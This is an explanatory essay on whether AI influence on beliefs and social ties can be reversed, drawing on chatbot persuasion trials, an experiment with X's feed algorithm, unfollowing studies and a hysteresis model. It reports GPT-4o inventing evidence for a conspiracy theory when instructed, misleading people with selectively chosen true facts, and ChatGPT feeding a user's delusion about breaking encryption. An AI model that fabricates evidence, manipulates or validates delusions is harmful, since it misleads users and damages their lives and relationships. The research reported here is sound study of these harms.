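# Testing whether AI influence on users' beliefs and social ties can be reversed

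## What does it mean to reverse an AI's influence on a person?

An AI system, such as a chatbot or a feed algorithm, influences people when it changes what they believe, what they favour or whom they spend time with. In most chatbot experiments, researchers ask people for their views just before and just after a conversation. Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Talk2AI* that studies frequently stop after a single exposure; their own dataset follows 770 Italian adults through four weekly conversations. Researchers who study reversibility start from the shift between the before and after answers, and ask whether it goes away and what makes it go away.

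*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes an American participant who was initially 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" (supposed chemicals in the trails behind aircraft) to control people's behaviour. The researchers had told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to argue for the theory, and it did so with invented evidence. Immediately afterwards, the participant was 99% confident. GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims in a second conversation, explaining for instance that the trails are ordinary contrails, and the participant's confidence fell to 10%.

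So this influence was reversible, at least within one sitting. But the correction followed at once, and nobody knows where the participant would have stood a month later without it. "Can it be reversed?" turns out to hold four separate questions:

1. Does the change fade with time, if nobody does anything about it?
2. Does it end once the person stops using the AI?
3. Does a correction undo it?
4. Does it end only when the person's old contacts or habits are back in place?

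Removal means ending a person's exposure to the AI and doing nothing else, while a correction is a later message or conversation meant to undo the change. After a one-off conversation, fading and removal are the same, because exposure ends with the chat. But when someone talks to a chatbot every day, the effect may hold steady while the use continues, and only taking the AI away will show whether it lasts.

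Removing an AI can fail to reverse its influence. In an experiment on the social network X, opinions shifted when researchers switched the feed algorithm on and did not shift back when they switched it off. This is called hysteresis, where a system's present state depends on its past, so removing a cause does not restore the earlier state. One possible reason is lock-in, where the AI has already changed a person's contacts or habits, or the opinions of the group around them, and these now sustain the change without the AI.

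Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes a longer case with several of these elements. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about pi in May 2025 and came to believe that the two of them had invented a mathematics that could break encryption. He warned government authorities in the United States and Canada. He began to doubt the belief when nobody replied, and gave it up after he took the claims to Google's Gemini chatbot, which eventually told him they were impossible. He was left with shame and isolation. He is now in therapy, and he says the key to getting through those feelings is the conversations members have about their experiences in a peer group he helped to found.

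### Beliefs, attitudes, actions and ties

In these studies, a belief is a person's confidence that a claim is true, which Costello and colleagues measure on a scale from 0 to 100. An attitude is how much a person favours something. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured attitudes by asking participants how much they agreed with UK policy stances, also from 0 to 100. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) compares a 10-point shift to that of a customer who enters a bar mildly against beer, talks to the barman and leaves lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

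Actions need to be measured separately from beliefs. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), AI conversations made people more likely to sign real petitions, by more than 10 percentage points, but the effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated. Chatbots tested by Costello and colleagues raised and lowered private belief in conspiracy theories by similar amounts, but where the models followed instructions, arguing against a theory shifted what people were willing to post online roughly three times as much as arguing for it.

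The effects of an action can also last longer than the influence that led to it. When Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI raise money for Save the Children, it increased donations by 21.3 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with a neutral chat. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision, but the charity still had the money from the first one.

Social ties here include ties with other people and attachment to the AI itself. Such attachment is the selling point of AI companions, chatbots that people use as a friend, partner or confidant. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) describes a US–UK survey in which nearly 80% of 18- to 34-year-olds reported some experience with chatbots for companionship. Far fewer felt an emotional bond with an AI. The rate was highest among 25- to 34-year-olds, at under 10%.

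A person's social ties may not recover when their beliefs do. A moderator of Brooks's support group, who goes by Dex, told NPR that some people who have recently come out of a delusion still speak of their chatbot with reverence. Dex's own marriage ended after his wife said she had begun communicating with spirits through ChatGPT, and he has given up hope of reconnecting with her. Even if her belief were fully corrected, the marriage might not recover.

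### Persuasion and manipulation

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use "persuasion" to mean influence on a belief or action that the person could, at least in theory, resist. The term covers both rational persuasion, which uses relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. It excludes coercion, which uses threats or irresistible incentives.

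Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts into three types: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure. One well-known account of the first type equates manipulation with hidden influence. This covers gaslighting and subliminal messages but not guilt trips or constant nagging, which people commonly call manipulative even though they are easy to notice.

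The line is also hard to draw in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits but also shames the client's body. When Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate claims, it still raised belief in them by about 4.5 points on average, apparently by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

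*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separately measures how often a model uses manipulative cues, as a proxy for harm in the process, and how far people's beliefs and behaviour change, as a proxy for harm in the outcome. Across 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India, the frequency of the cues did not consistently predict their success. Counting cues is therefore a poor way to predict even the immediate change, and there is little reason to expect it to work better for predicting how long the change lasts. Whether or not the influence counts as manipulation, testing if it can be reversed requires measuring its effects on people.

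### How an experiment isolates the influence

One person's ratings before and after using an AI cannot show what effect the AI had, because people's answers also change on their own and in response to the news. Experimenters therefore randomly assign participants either to the persuasive AI or to a control group that doesn't use it. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a later difference between them reflects the AI's effect, apart from sampling error.

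The choice of control group affects what a study measures. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs static information cards that leaned to one side, so their estimates measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. Costello and colleagues had no neutral group, because earlier work with the same set-up had found essentially no change among people who discussed something unrelated. Their figures are changes from participants' starting points.

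The intention-to-treat effect compares everyone assigned to a treatment with everyone assigned to the control group, whether or not they complied. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports intention-to-treat effects for an assistant that argued one side of the debate on universal basic income in its conversations with users. Including everyone matters even more in a trial that takes a chatbot away, because some participants will quietly keep using it. Dropping them would probably exclude the most attached users and make removal look easier than it is.

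Studies report results in percentage points, which here means points on the 0–100 scale, or in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely answers vary. In Costello and colleagues' first study, the chatbot raised conspiracy belief by 13.6 points, or 1.19 SD. The SD figure is so large partly because the researchers had picked people who were unsure, whose starting ratings were close together (the figures imply an SD of about 11 points). In a population with an SD of 30 points, the same shift would be less than half an SD.

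### Four quantities

The immediate effect is the difference between the treated and control groups right after exposure. The residual effect is the difference that remains at a later date. Two ratios follow:

retention = residual effect ÷ immediate effect

reversal fraction = 1 − (effect with the reversing step ÷ effect without it)

The second formula compares, on the same date, people who have received a correction or lost access to the AI with people who have not.

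In a hypothetical study, a chatbot raises people's agreement with a policy to 10 points above the control group's. A month later the gap is 4 points, so retention is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%. The researchers then give half of the treated people a correction. The gap falls to 1 point for that half and stays at 4 for the others. The correction has removed three of the four remaining points, so its reversal fraction is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Comparing the final 1 point with the original 10 would give 90%, which overstates the correction's effect because six of those points had faded before it was given.

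A reversal fraction of 0 means that the step did nothing, and 1 means that it undid the whole change. Above 1, people end up beyond their starting point. This happens in real data: in Costello and colleagues' first study, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points after the chatbot had raised it by 13.6, for a reversal fraction of about 1.4, and participants finished 5.8 points below where they began. (With no neutral group, this calculation uses before-and-after changes in place of differences from a control.)

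Studies have also measured retention. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. Hackenburg and colleagues re-surveyed their participants after five to ten months and found that an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9, which they report as 14% retention. They calculated both numbers from the same re-surveyed conversations so that a change in who answered the survey could not be mistaken for a fading effect.

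Such percentages are less precise than they look. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 points runs from 0.4 to 3.3, so retention could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%, even treating the immediate effect as exact. Where the immediate effect is close to zero, as in the eight-week trial on basic income, the percentage means very little. It is also an average, so retention of 14% could mean that everybody kept a seventh of the change, or that one person in seven kept all of it and the rest kept none. Those two outcomes would need quite different remedies.

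### Lasting, irreversible, harmful

Psychologists who study the strength of attitudes distinguish two properties that the word "durable" can refer to. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, describe strong attitudes as both stable over time and resistant to efforts to change them. These properties often occur together, but an attitude can have one without the other. Someone may believe for thirty years that a certain river is the longest in the country, because nobody ever said otherwise, and drop the idea on opening an atlas. That belief is stable but reversible. A voter in the last week of a campaign may dismiss every counter-argument and have lost interest by spring, in which case the attitude was resistant but not stable.

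High retention is therefore no evidence that an influence is irreversible, nor does low retention show that a correction would have worked at the time. Calling an influence irreversible also means that no remedy would work, including those nobody has tried. A failed correction in an experiment shows only that this particular correction did not work at that dose and after that delay.

A lasting influence is not necessarily harmful, and few people would want to reverse the one reported in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026). People who held conspiratorial views about the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life or the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk talked to a chatbot within days of the event, and their belief in those conspiracies fell. One to two months later, some analyses, though not all, also found less belief in other conspiracy theories.

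The AI's honesty doesn't settle whether its influence was harmful, either. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a person who is persuaded by good reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal, but has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Reversal needs the same scrutiny. Costello and colleagues' participants ended up believing their theories less than they had at the start. An automated fact-check rated 91% of those theories false and 2% true, so most participants had moved closer to the truth. If the theories had been true, the same reversal fraction of 1.4 would have meant that participants had moved further from it.

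## What happened when social media algorithms were switched on and off?

Twitter originally showed users posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In 2016 it introduced a feed that machine-learning models rank separately for each user, according to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021). By the summer of 2023 the platform had become X, and users could choose between the chronological feed in the "Following" tab and the algorithmic feed in the "For you" tab. The algorithmic feed moves some posts up, hides others and adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

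Because everyone had this choice, researchers could pay volunteers to use one tab or the other without needing X's cooperation. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Their experiment with switching the algorithm on and off is the most direct evidence so far that removing an algorithm may not undo its influence, though it doesn't prove this.

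### The experiment on X

The polling company YouGov recruited people in the United States who said they used X at least several times a month. In July 2023, 6,043 of them completed a first survey, and each was randomly assigned to one of the two feeds. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to that feed and completing a second survey. Of the 6,043, 4,965 came back for the second survey, on average 50 days later.

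Before the study, 76% of these people had been using the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 24% had been using the chronological one. The random draw therefore produced two experiments at once:

- Of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, 580 switched to the algorithm and 626 stayed where they were.
- Of the 3,759 people who started on the algorithm, 1,841 switched to the chronological feed and 1,918 stayed where they were.

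In both cases, the people who stayed on their original feed are the control group for those who switched. The main results are intention-to-treat effects, so they include participants who went back to their old feed. About 85% of participants said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and 89% of those who installed a browser extension that recorded their feed were on the correct setting.

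Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching on the algorithm moved opinion to the right. Gauthier and colleagues combined all their questions about policy and current news into one index, on which people who switched the algorithm on finished 0.12 SD more conservative than people who didn't (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Those who switched put conservative policy priorities further ahead of liberal ones (0.11 SD), were more inclined to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (0.08 SD), and took more pro-Kremlin positions on the war in Ukraine (0.12 SD). They also engaged more with X (0.14 SD).

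For people who started on the algorithm, switching it off had almost no effect. Their overall index differed from the control group's by 0.017 SD, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (P = 0.453) and, if anything, in the conservative direction. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (2026) that the team had expected the algorithm to have some effect but had not expected the effect to be so clearly one-directional.

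The unadjusted averages make the pattern easier to see:

| | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed on algorithm | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

After seven weeks, people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm were about where its regular users already stood. Regular users who switched to the chronological feed for seven weeks stayed about where they were. Only people who kept the chronological feed throughout looked different. Hysteresis would produce this pattern. But random assignment only makes comparisons fair within each starting group, so the similarity between new and regular users of the algorithm is suggestive and could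 partly be a coincidence.

Partisanship (which party people identify with) and affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the opposing one) did not change when the algorithm was switched on or off. Gauthier and colleagues combined the two into one measure, and the effect on it was −0.004 SD for switching on and 0.002 SD for switching off. Hodler's employer, the University of St.Gallen, suggests that opinions on current issues shift more quickly than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change. The shift in opinions also seems to have happened mostly among Republicans and Independents and hardly at all among Democrats, although the sample is too small to be sure.

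### Is the asymmetry real?

One of these results is statistically significant and the other isn't, but that alone doesn't mean that they differ. Two estimates of the same effect can easily fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold, for instance if one group is so small that its estimate is very noisy. Here the null result comes from the larger group, which is reassuring. The better test is whether the two effects add up to zero, as they would if switching the algorithm off exactly reversed the effect of switching it on.

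Gauthier and colleagues include formal tests of symmetry in their supplementary material. The published estimates are also enough for a rough version. A P value of 0.004 corresponds to an estimate 2.88 standard errors from zero, and a P value of 0.453 to one 0.75 standard errors from zero. So:

standard error of switching on ≈ 0.124 ÷ 2.88 ≈ 0.043

standard error of switching off ≈ 0.017 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.023

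z = (0.124 + 0.017) ÷ √(0.043² + 0.023²) ≈ 2.9

This calculation uses rounded figures and treats the two estimates as independent, which is reasonable because they come from different people. A z of 2.9 means that the sum lies 2.9 standard errors from zero. If the effects were equal and opposite, chance would produce a sum at least that far from zero about four times in a thousand, so the asymmetry is unlikely to be noise.

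The 95% confidence interval for the effect of switching the algorithm off runs from roughly −0.03 to 0.06 SD. Even at the end most favourable to reversal, seven weeks without the algorithm would have moved opinion back by only 0.03 SD, a little over a fifth of the effect that switching it on had on other people.

Engagement rose by 0.14 SD when the algorithm was switched on and fell by 0.055 SD when it was switched off (P = 0.081). The same test on these figures gives a z of only about 1.3, so it's quite possible that people engage more with X when they have the algorithm and less when they don't. Whatever kept opinions in place may not have kept engagement up.

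### Different people with different histories

The calculation shows that the two effects differ, but not why. The explanation that would most complicate the result is that the two groups contain different sorts of people. The experiment did not randomise which feed users started on. Those who started on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and they were slightly older, more often white, more likely to have a college education (63% against 56%) and more likely to use X for hard news.

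Gauthier and colleagues addressed this in two ways. First, they re-weighted each group to match the other's demographic profile, and the asymmetry remained. Second, they used the survey data to predict who would be on the chronological feed. If demographics explained the difference, people with the profile of a chronological user should have reacted like one whichever feed they had been using, but they didn't. Neither check accounts for traits the survey didn't measure. For example, someone who bothers to turn off an algorithm may have a stronger desire for control and may react differently to unfamiliar posts. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

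The groups' histories differ too. Someone who began the experiment on the algorithmic feed in 2023 could have been using a ranked feed since 2016, so seven weeks without it may have followed as much as seven years with it. A longer break might have had more effect. The kind of content the algorithm promoted may also predate Elon Musk's purchase of the platform in 2022. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* used a control group of nearly two million daily active accounts that Twitter had kept on a chronological feed, and found that the algorithm already amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries it covered.

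Nobody knows what the regular users believed before they first used the algorithm. If it had moved them to the right, their failure to move back is evidence of a lasting influence, but if it hadn't, there was nothing to reverse. The experiment cannot tell these cases apart, so it gives no reversal fraction.

The study also gives no retention figure for the newcomers, because they were still using the algorithm when they answered the second survey. Their 0.12 SD is an immediate effect. Nature Asia writes in its summary of the paper that the effects "endure even after algorithmic curation is removed", but establishing that would have required a group whose algorithm was switched on and then off again, and the study had no such group.

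The closest study to such a test is *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), an audit of the two feeds in which the same people used both. After a week of observation, software held each participant to one feed for a week, then to the other for a week. The content they saw changed quickly and by a lot, but their attitudes and their perceptions of the news stayed largely stable, so there was no shift to reverse. A week on each feed may be too short to shift attitudes or perceptions.

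### How followed accounts could hold a change in place

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by arguing that the algorithm changes whom people follow, and that the chronological feed is made up of posts from the accounts they follow. This would be a case of lock-in, and it doesn't depend on differences in personality. They support the explanation with data on each step.

Several hundred participants ran the browser extension, which saved the first 100 posts each of them would see in the algorithmic feed and in the chronological feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, while posts by news organisations were 58% less common. Democrats also saw more conservative posts in the algorithmic feed, where these made up 9.3% of political posts, compared with 5.4% in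 the chronological feed.

People then follow some of the accounts they see. The researchers collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed after the experiment. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who had switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists than those who hadn't (0.18 SD, P = 0.010). The two groups did not differ significantly in how many liberal accounts or news outlets they followed.

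Those new follows change the chronological feed, which the extension captured even for people who weren't using it. After seven weeks on the algorithm, people's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the control group's did, a difference of 9 percentage points (with a wide confidence interval of 2.6 to 15.5 points). There had been no such gap before the experiment. So if these people had switched back to the chronological feed, it would have been more conservative than when they left it.

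Regular users of the algorithm were presumably in that position already. When they switched it off, the share of conservative activists among the accounts they followed barely changed (−0.010 SD, P = 0.790), and the share of conservative posts in their feeds did not fall significantly. They did see more posts from news outlets, both liberal and conservative, and fewer from liberal activists. The effect of switching off on content was therefore not the opposite of the effect of switching on. However, the measurements of what people saw after the seven weeks come from only 599 participants, and Gauthier and colleagues advise caution about them.

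The evidence is weakest for the last link, from the followed accounts to the opinions. The experiment randomised feeds, not follows, so it shows that follows and opinions both changed, but not that the new follows sustained the new opinions. People may have kept their new views simply because nothing came along to change them, in which case the opinions would have lasted even if every new account had vanished from the feed. Removing the new follows would therefore help reverse the influence if they sustain the opinions, but not if the opinions persist on their own.

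### Do people ever clear out the accounts they follow?

Users rarely unfollow accounts unprompted. Ashkinaze, Gilbert and Budak (2024), in *The Dynamics of (Not) Unfollowing Misinformation Spreaders*, tracked Twitter users from March to October 2023, a period that includes the experiment on X. Accounts that had shared health misinformation lost 0.52% of those followers a month. If that rate stayed constant, half of the ties would remain after about eleven years.

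Other accounts didn't fare much worse. In the same sample, people cut 4.33% of their ties to accounts that weren't misinformation spreaders over the whole period, against 3.3% of their ties to the spreaders. That works out at roughly 1% of ordinary ties every seven weeks, so a user who followed 500 accounts would drop five or six of them in the time that the X experiment lasted. Seven weeks is nowhere near long enough for a follow list to correct itself. (The spreaders in this study were ordinary users with fewer than 20,000 followers, often in mutual follow relationships, which people are especially slow to end. Ties to well-known activists may be looser.)

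In one hint of self-correction, people who followed many misinformation spreaders at the start were more likely to unfollow any one of them, perhaps because the posts became repetitive. This pattern was stronger among liberals than conservatives. But unfollowing was so rare overall that the difference has little practical effect.

Gentle encouragement doesn't seem to help. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (Kurek, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment that used advertisements to encourage 28,582 X users who followed inaccurate sources to follow accurate ones. The users' follow networks did not change.

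Paying users to unfollow accounts does work, and it provides some of the evidence that the X experiment lacks. In *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity*, researchers paid Twitter/X users to unfollow hyperpartisan influencers. Their feelings towards the opposing party improved by 23.5% compared with the control group's, and the effect lasted for at least six months. They also engaged with more accurate news and were more satisfied with their feeds, and their engagement with the platform didn't drop.

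Here the researchers changed the follow list directly, which provides causal evidence that the accounts people follow affect how they feel about politics. An earlier experiment by the economist Ro'ee Levy supports the same conclusion. People who subscribed to news outlets they disagreed with became slightly less polarized, by about 0.03 SD. The unfollowing result only partly matches the X experiment, because unfollowing changed people's feelings towards the other party and X's algorithm did not. Nobody has yet paid people to drop the accounts they found through an algorithm and then checked whether their views on Ukraine or Trump returned to what they had been.

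The effect may have lasted six months because people tend to leave their follow lists alone, whether that means keeping accounts they no longer want or not returning to ones they have dropped. Once they unfollow an account, they need to do nothing more to keep it out of their chronological feed. If this explanation is right, prompting people once to unfollow certain accounts could achieve what seven weeks without an algorithm could not. But the opinions might also have lasted even if people had gone back to the influencers.

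### Switching off Facebook's algorithm, and switching off Facebook

Before the X experiment, the main evidence on feed algorithms came from a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Academics working with Meta, which owns both platforms, moved users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. The political content in their feeds changed substantially and they engaged less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

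Gauthier and colleagues suggest that switching off Facebook's algorithm had no detectable political effect because the algorithm had already influenced users years earlier, and they still followed the accounts it had led them to. This is plausible, since switching off X's algorithm also had no detectable effect. But the Meta study would have found the same result if Facebook's algorithm had never had any political influence, and it had no group switching from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one, which could have distinguished these explanations. Facebook and X also differ in their owners' aims and in how political they are.

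Other trials on Meta's platforms in 2020 took away particular kinds of content, such as reshared posts, and again found no change in attitudes. One of these is hard to explain by followed accounts. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, researchers cut the amount of content that people saw from repeat publishers of misinformation by about 70% for several months, and found no measurable effect on any of numerous outcomes, even among people who had been seeing a lot of it. These sources could not have been sustaining anyone's opinions through the feed at their old strength, since most of their posts were gone. Either the opinions lasted without them or the posts had done little to begin with. (The average user had seen few of them anyway.)

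Deactivation experiments, in which randomly chosen users give up a service for a set time, remove far more than a change of feed does. People who leave Facebook stop seeing the accounts they follow as well as the algorithm's ranking. If those accounts keep users' opinions from changing, leaving should shift opinions even where a change of feed does not. Gauthier and colleagues point to two trials consistent with this. Deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. Deactivating it during the 2020 election reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold that trial's researchers had set in advance.

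This is only loose support. The 2018 trial changed polarization, which X's algorithm didn't affect, while the 2020 result resembles the X findings but is statistically weak. Leaving Facebook also deprives people of news and contact with friends and frees up the time they spent there, and any of these could alter their politics.

Another limitation of all these trials is that they compare individuals while the rest of the platform carries on as before. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) used a model fitted to Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022 to simulate moving everybody to a chronological feed at once. In the simulation, audiences became less segregated from one another in every month, a change that a study of individual attitudes would miss. But people in the model can only retweet politicians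 and news outlets that they had retweeted in the previous month, so it leaves out the new connections that are central to the explanation of what happened on X.

### Changing the posts instead of the feed

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports a field experiment that kept people on X's algorithmic feed but changed its contents. A browser extension sent each post to a language model, which flagged political posts that showed at least four of eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. Over a week in the summer of 2024, the researchers moved flagged posts far down the feeds of some of the 1,256 participants and showed others extra flagged posts.

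The effects were nearly symmetrical. On a scale from 0 to 100 degrees, feelings towards the opposing party warmed by 2.11 degrees when people saw fewer of these posts and cooled by 2.48 degrees when they saw more. Both figures come from a survey taken the day after the experiment ended.

This seems to contradict the X experiment, where only adding the algorithm made a difference, possibly because the extension acted on posts regardless of who wrote them. A chronological feed still shows the angriest posts from activists the user follows, whereas the extension pushed them far down the feed. Reducing exposure to hostile posts may therefore work even when switching off the ranking algorithm does not.

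The two effects also came from very different changes in exposure. The researchers cut exposure to the flagged posts by 91% to get a warming of about 2 degrees, but increased it by only 23% to get a cooling of about the same size. Adding hostility may therefore have a larger effect per post than removing it, although both estimates have wide confidence intervals (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming). As on X, one group saw more of the posts and a different group saw fewer, so the near-equal effects don't establish that someone who had cooled towards the other party would warm again once the extra posts stopped.

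The experiment also measured emotions. In questions inside the feed, anger rose or fell by about 5 points out of 100, depending on the treatment, while the survey afterwards showed no significant effect on emotions. This difference may not mean that the effect faded quickly. The survey asked people how they had felt when reading social media over the past week, not how they felt afterwards, and it used a cruder five-point scale, so it may have been a less sensitive measure of the same feelings.

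In *The Elite Effect*, Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues (2026) used a mobile app to hide political leaders' posts from people's X timelines. This made users less susceptible to misinformation and less likely to share content from low-credibility sources. On Bluesky, a smaller network, another team compared a feed ranked for engagement with a chronological feed and a redesigned one that demotes toxic content and the most prolific posters. Northwestern University (2026) reports that the redesigned feed reduced exposure to toxic posts without making the platform less enjoyable.

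The longest and largest of these experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested five alternative algorithms on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Some of the algorithms promoted posts that bridge political divides, and one added reliable news. Together they reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD, which included narrowing the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees. The browser extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones. Changing the feeds on both might have a larger effect.

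Stray and colleagues call the improvement sustainable because a platform could run such algorithms indefinitely. That is a reasonable claim about an influence that continues, and six months is long enough to suggest that people don't simply get used to the new feed. But the last survey took place in January 2025 and the extension kept re-ranking posts until February, so the study did not measure how participants felt about the other party after their old feeds returned.

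## Why can removing a cause fail to undo its effect?

A steel needle stroked with a magnet becomes a magnet itself, and it stays one after the first magnet is removed. Undoing the effect requires a further step, such as heating the needle or applying a magnetic field in the opposite direction.

This behaviour is called hysteresis, from the Greek for "lagging behind". The physicist James Alfred Ewing coined the term in 1881 to describe magnetic materials. In *On effects of retentiveness in the magnetisation of iron and steel* (1882), he recalled that he had also seen hysteresis when he gradually loaded and unloaded a stretched iron wire. The wire's thermoelectric quality (roughly, the voltage it produces when one end is hotter than the other) lagged behind the load. When he plotted one against the other, the loading and unloading curves enclosed a wide area. While running those experiments,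 he realised how much about hysteresis in magnetised iron remained to be investigated.

That enclosed area, or loop, is characteristic of hysteresis. The same load gives two different readings, depending on whether the load is increasing or decreasing.

Some loops appear only because the wire takes time to respond. Loading it more slowly narrows such a loop, and loading it slowly enough closes it. Other loops stay open however slowly the load changes, and many scientists reserve the word "hysteresis" for these. For opinions, the first kind of loop corresponds to an influence that takes a while to wear off, and the second to one that won't wear off at all.

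A thermostat is designed to have the lasting kind of loop. It might switch the heating on below 18°C and off above 22°C. At 20°C the heating may be on or off, and the temperature alone is not enough to tell which.

Economists found similar gaps between thresholds. A company may build a factory only if its product sells for at least $12, but keep the factory running at any price above $8. At $10, whether the company has a factory depends on past prices. Economists also use the word "hysteresis" for unemployment that stays high after a recession ends because people who were out of work have lost skills and contacts. *Toward Understanding of the Social Hysteresis*, a review of simulation models, gives other examples, including employees' delayed response to wage incentives and the persistence of low vaccination rates.

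In ecology, the usual example is a shallow lake. Fertiliser running off fields feeds algae, which cloud the water until the plants on the bottom die for lack of light. Without plants to hold the mud in place, the water stays cloudy. The plants return only after the fertiliser falls far below the level at which the lake first turned cloudy.

### A model of a group that can get stuck

A simple model shows how people who influence one another can behave like the lake. Suppose everyone in a group supports one of two options. Let m be the average opinion, which is +1 if everybody supports the first option, −1 if everybody supports the second and 0 if the group is evenly split. People reconsider one at a time, and each picks the first option with probability

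P = ½ (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here h is the outside push, positive if it favours the first option, and β is the pull of the majority. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1. If β is 0, people choose at random. If β is 2 and the push is 0.1, each person in an evenly split group picks the first option about 60% of the time. A push of 0.1 affects a person as much as seeing the group move from 50–50 to 55–45.

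The group comes to rest when people's choices reproduce the average they are responding to:

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

Physicists use this equation for magnets, where h is the external magnetic field and β is the inverse of temperature. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) applies it to simulated groups of language models.

The left side of the equation is a straight line with a slope of 1. The right side is an S-curve whose steepest slope is β. When β is below 1, the curve is always flatter than the line, so they cross exactly once. The group then has one resting state for each value of the push, and earlier pushes don't affect where it settles. With β = 0.5, for example, a push of 0.3 moves the average from 0 to about 0.28, and the average returns to 0 once the push ends.

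When β is above 1, the line and the curve can cross three times. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, they cross at about +0.97, −0.20 and −0.93. The outer two crossings are stable, but the middle one is unstable because a group slightly to either side of it moves further away. So under the same push, a group can settle with nearly 99% of its members supporting the first option or with about 3.5% supporting it, depending on its past.

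A stronger push eventually removes this choice. As h rises, the lower resting state and the unstable crossing move towards each other, meet and disappear. At the moment they meet, the line only touches the curve, so the two have the same slope as well as the same value. The slope of the curve is β(1 − tanh²[β(m + h)]), and tanh[β(m + h)] equals m at any resting state, which gives

β(1 − m²) = 1, so m = ±√(1 − 1/β)

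Rearranging the original equation gives h = artanh(m)/β − m, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Putting in the negative value of m, for a group about to be tipped upwards, gives the threshold:

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β

For β = 2, h_c is 0.707 − 0.881/2, or about 0.27, and the threshold for tipping the group back is −0.27. Both thresholds move away from zero as the majority's pull gets stronger, so a more conformist group is harder to tip and harder to tip back. For example, h_c is about 0.05 at β = 1.2 and 0.43 at β = 3.

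### Once around the loop

The table shows a group with β = 2 as the push rises slowly from −0.3 to 0.3 and then falls again. Each number is the average opinion once the group has settled.

| Push (h) | While the push is rising | While the push is falling |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| −0.2 | −0.98 | +0.87 |
| −0.1 | −0.97 | +0.93 |
| 0 | −0.96 | +0.96 |
| 0.1 | −0.93 | +0.97 |
| 0.2 | −0.87 | +0.98 |
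| 0.3 | +0.99 | +0.99 |

Suppose a group starts with no push and an average of −0.96. Raising the push to 0.2 barely changes the average, so an observer might conclude that the group can't be influenced. Just past 0.27, almost everyone changes sides. When the push returns to zero, the average falls only from +0.99 to +0.96. It is still +0.87 when the push reaches −0.2, and it drops sharply just past −0.27.

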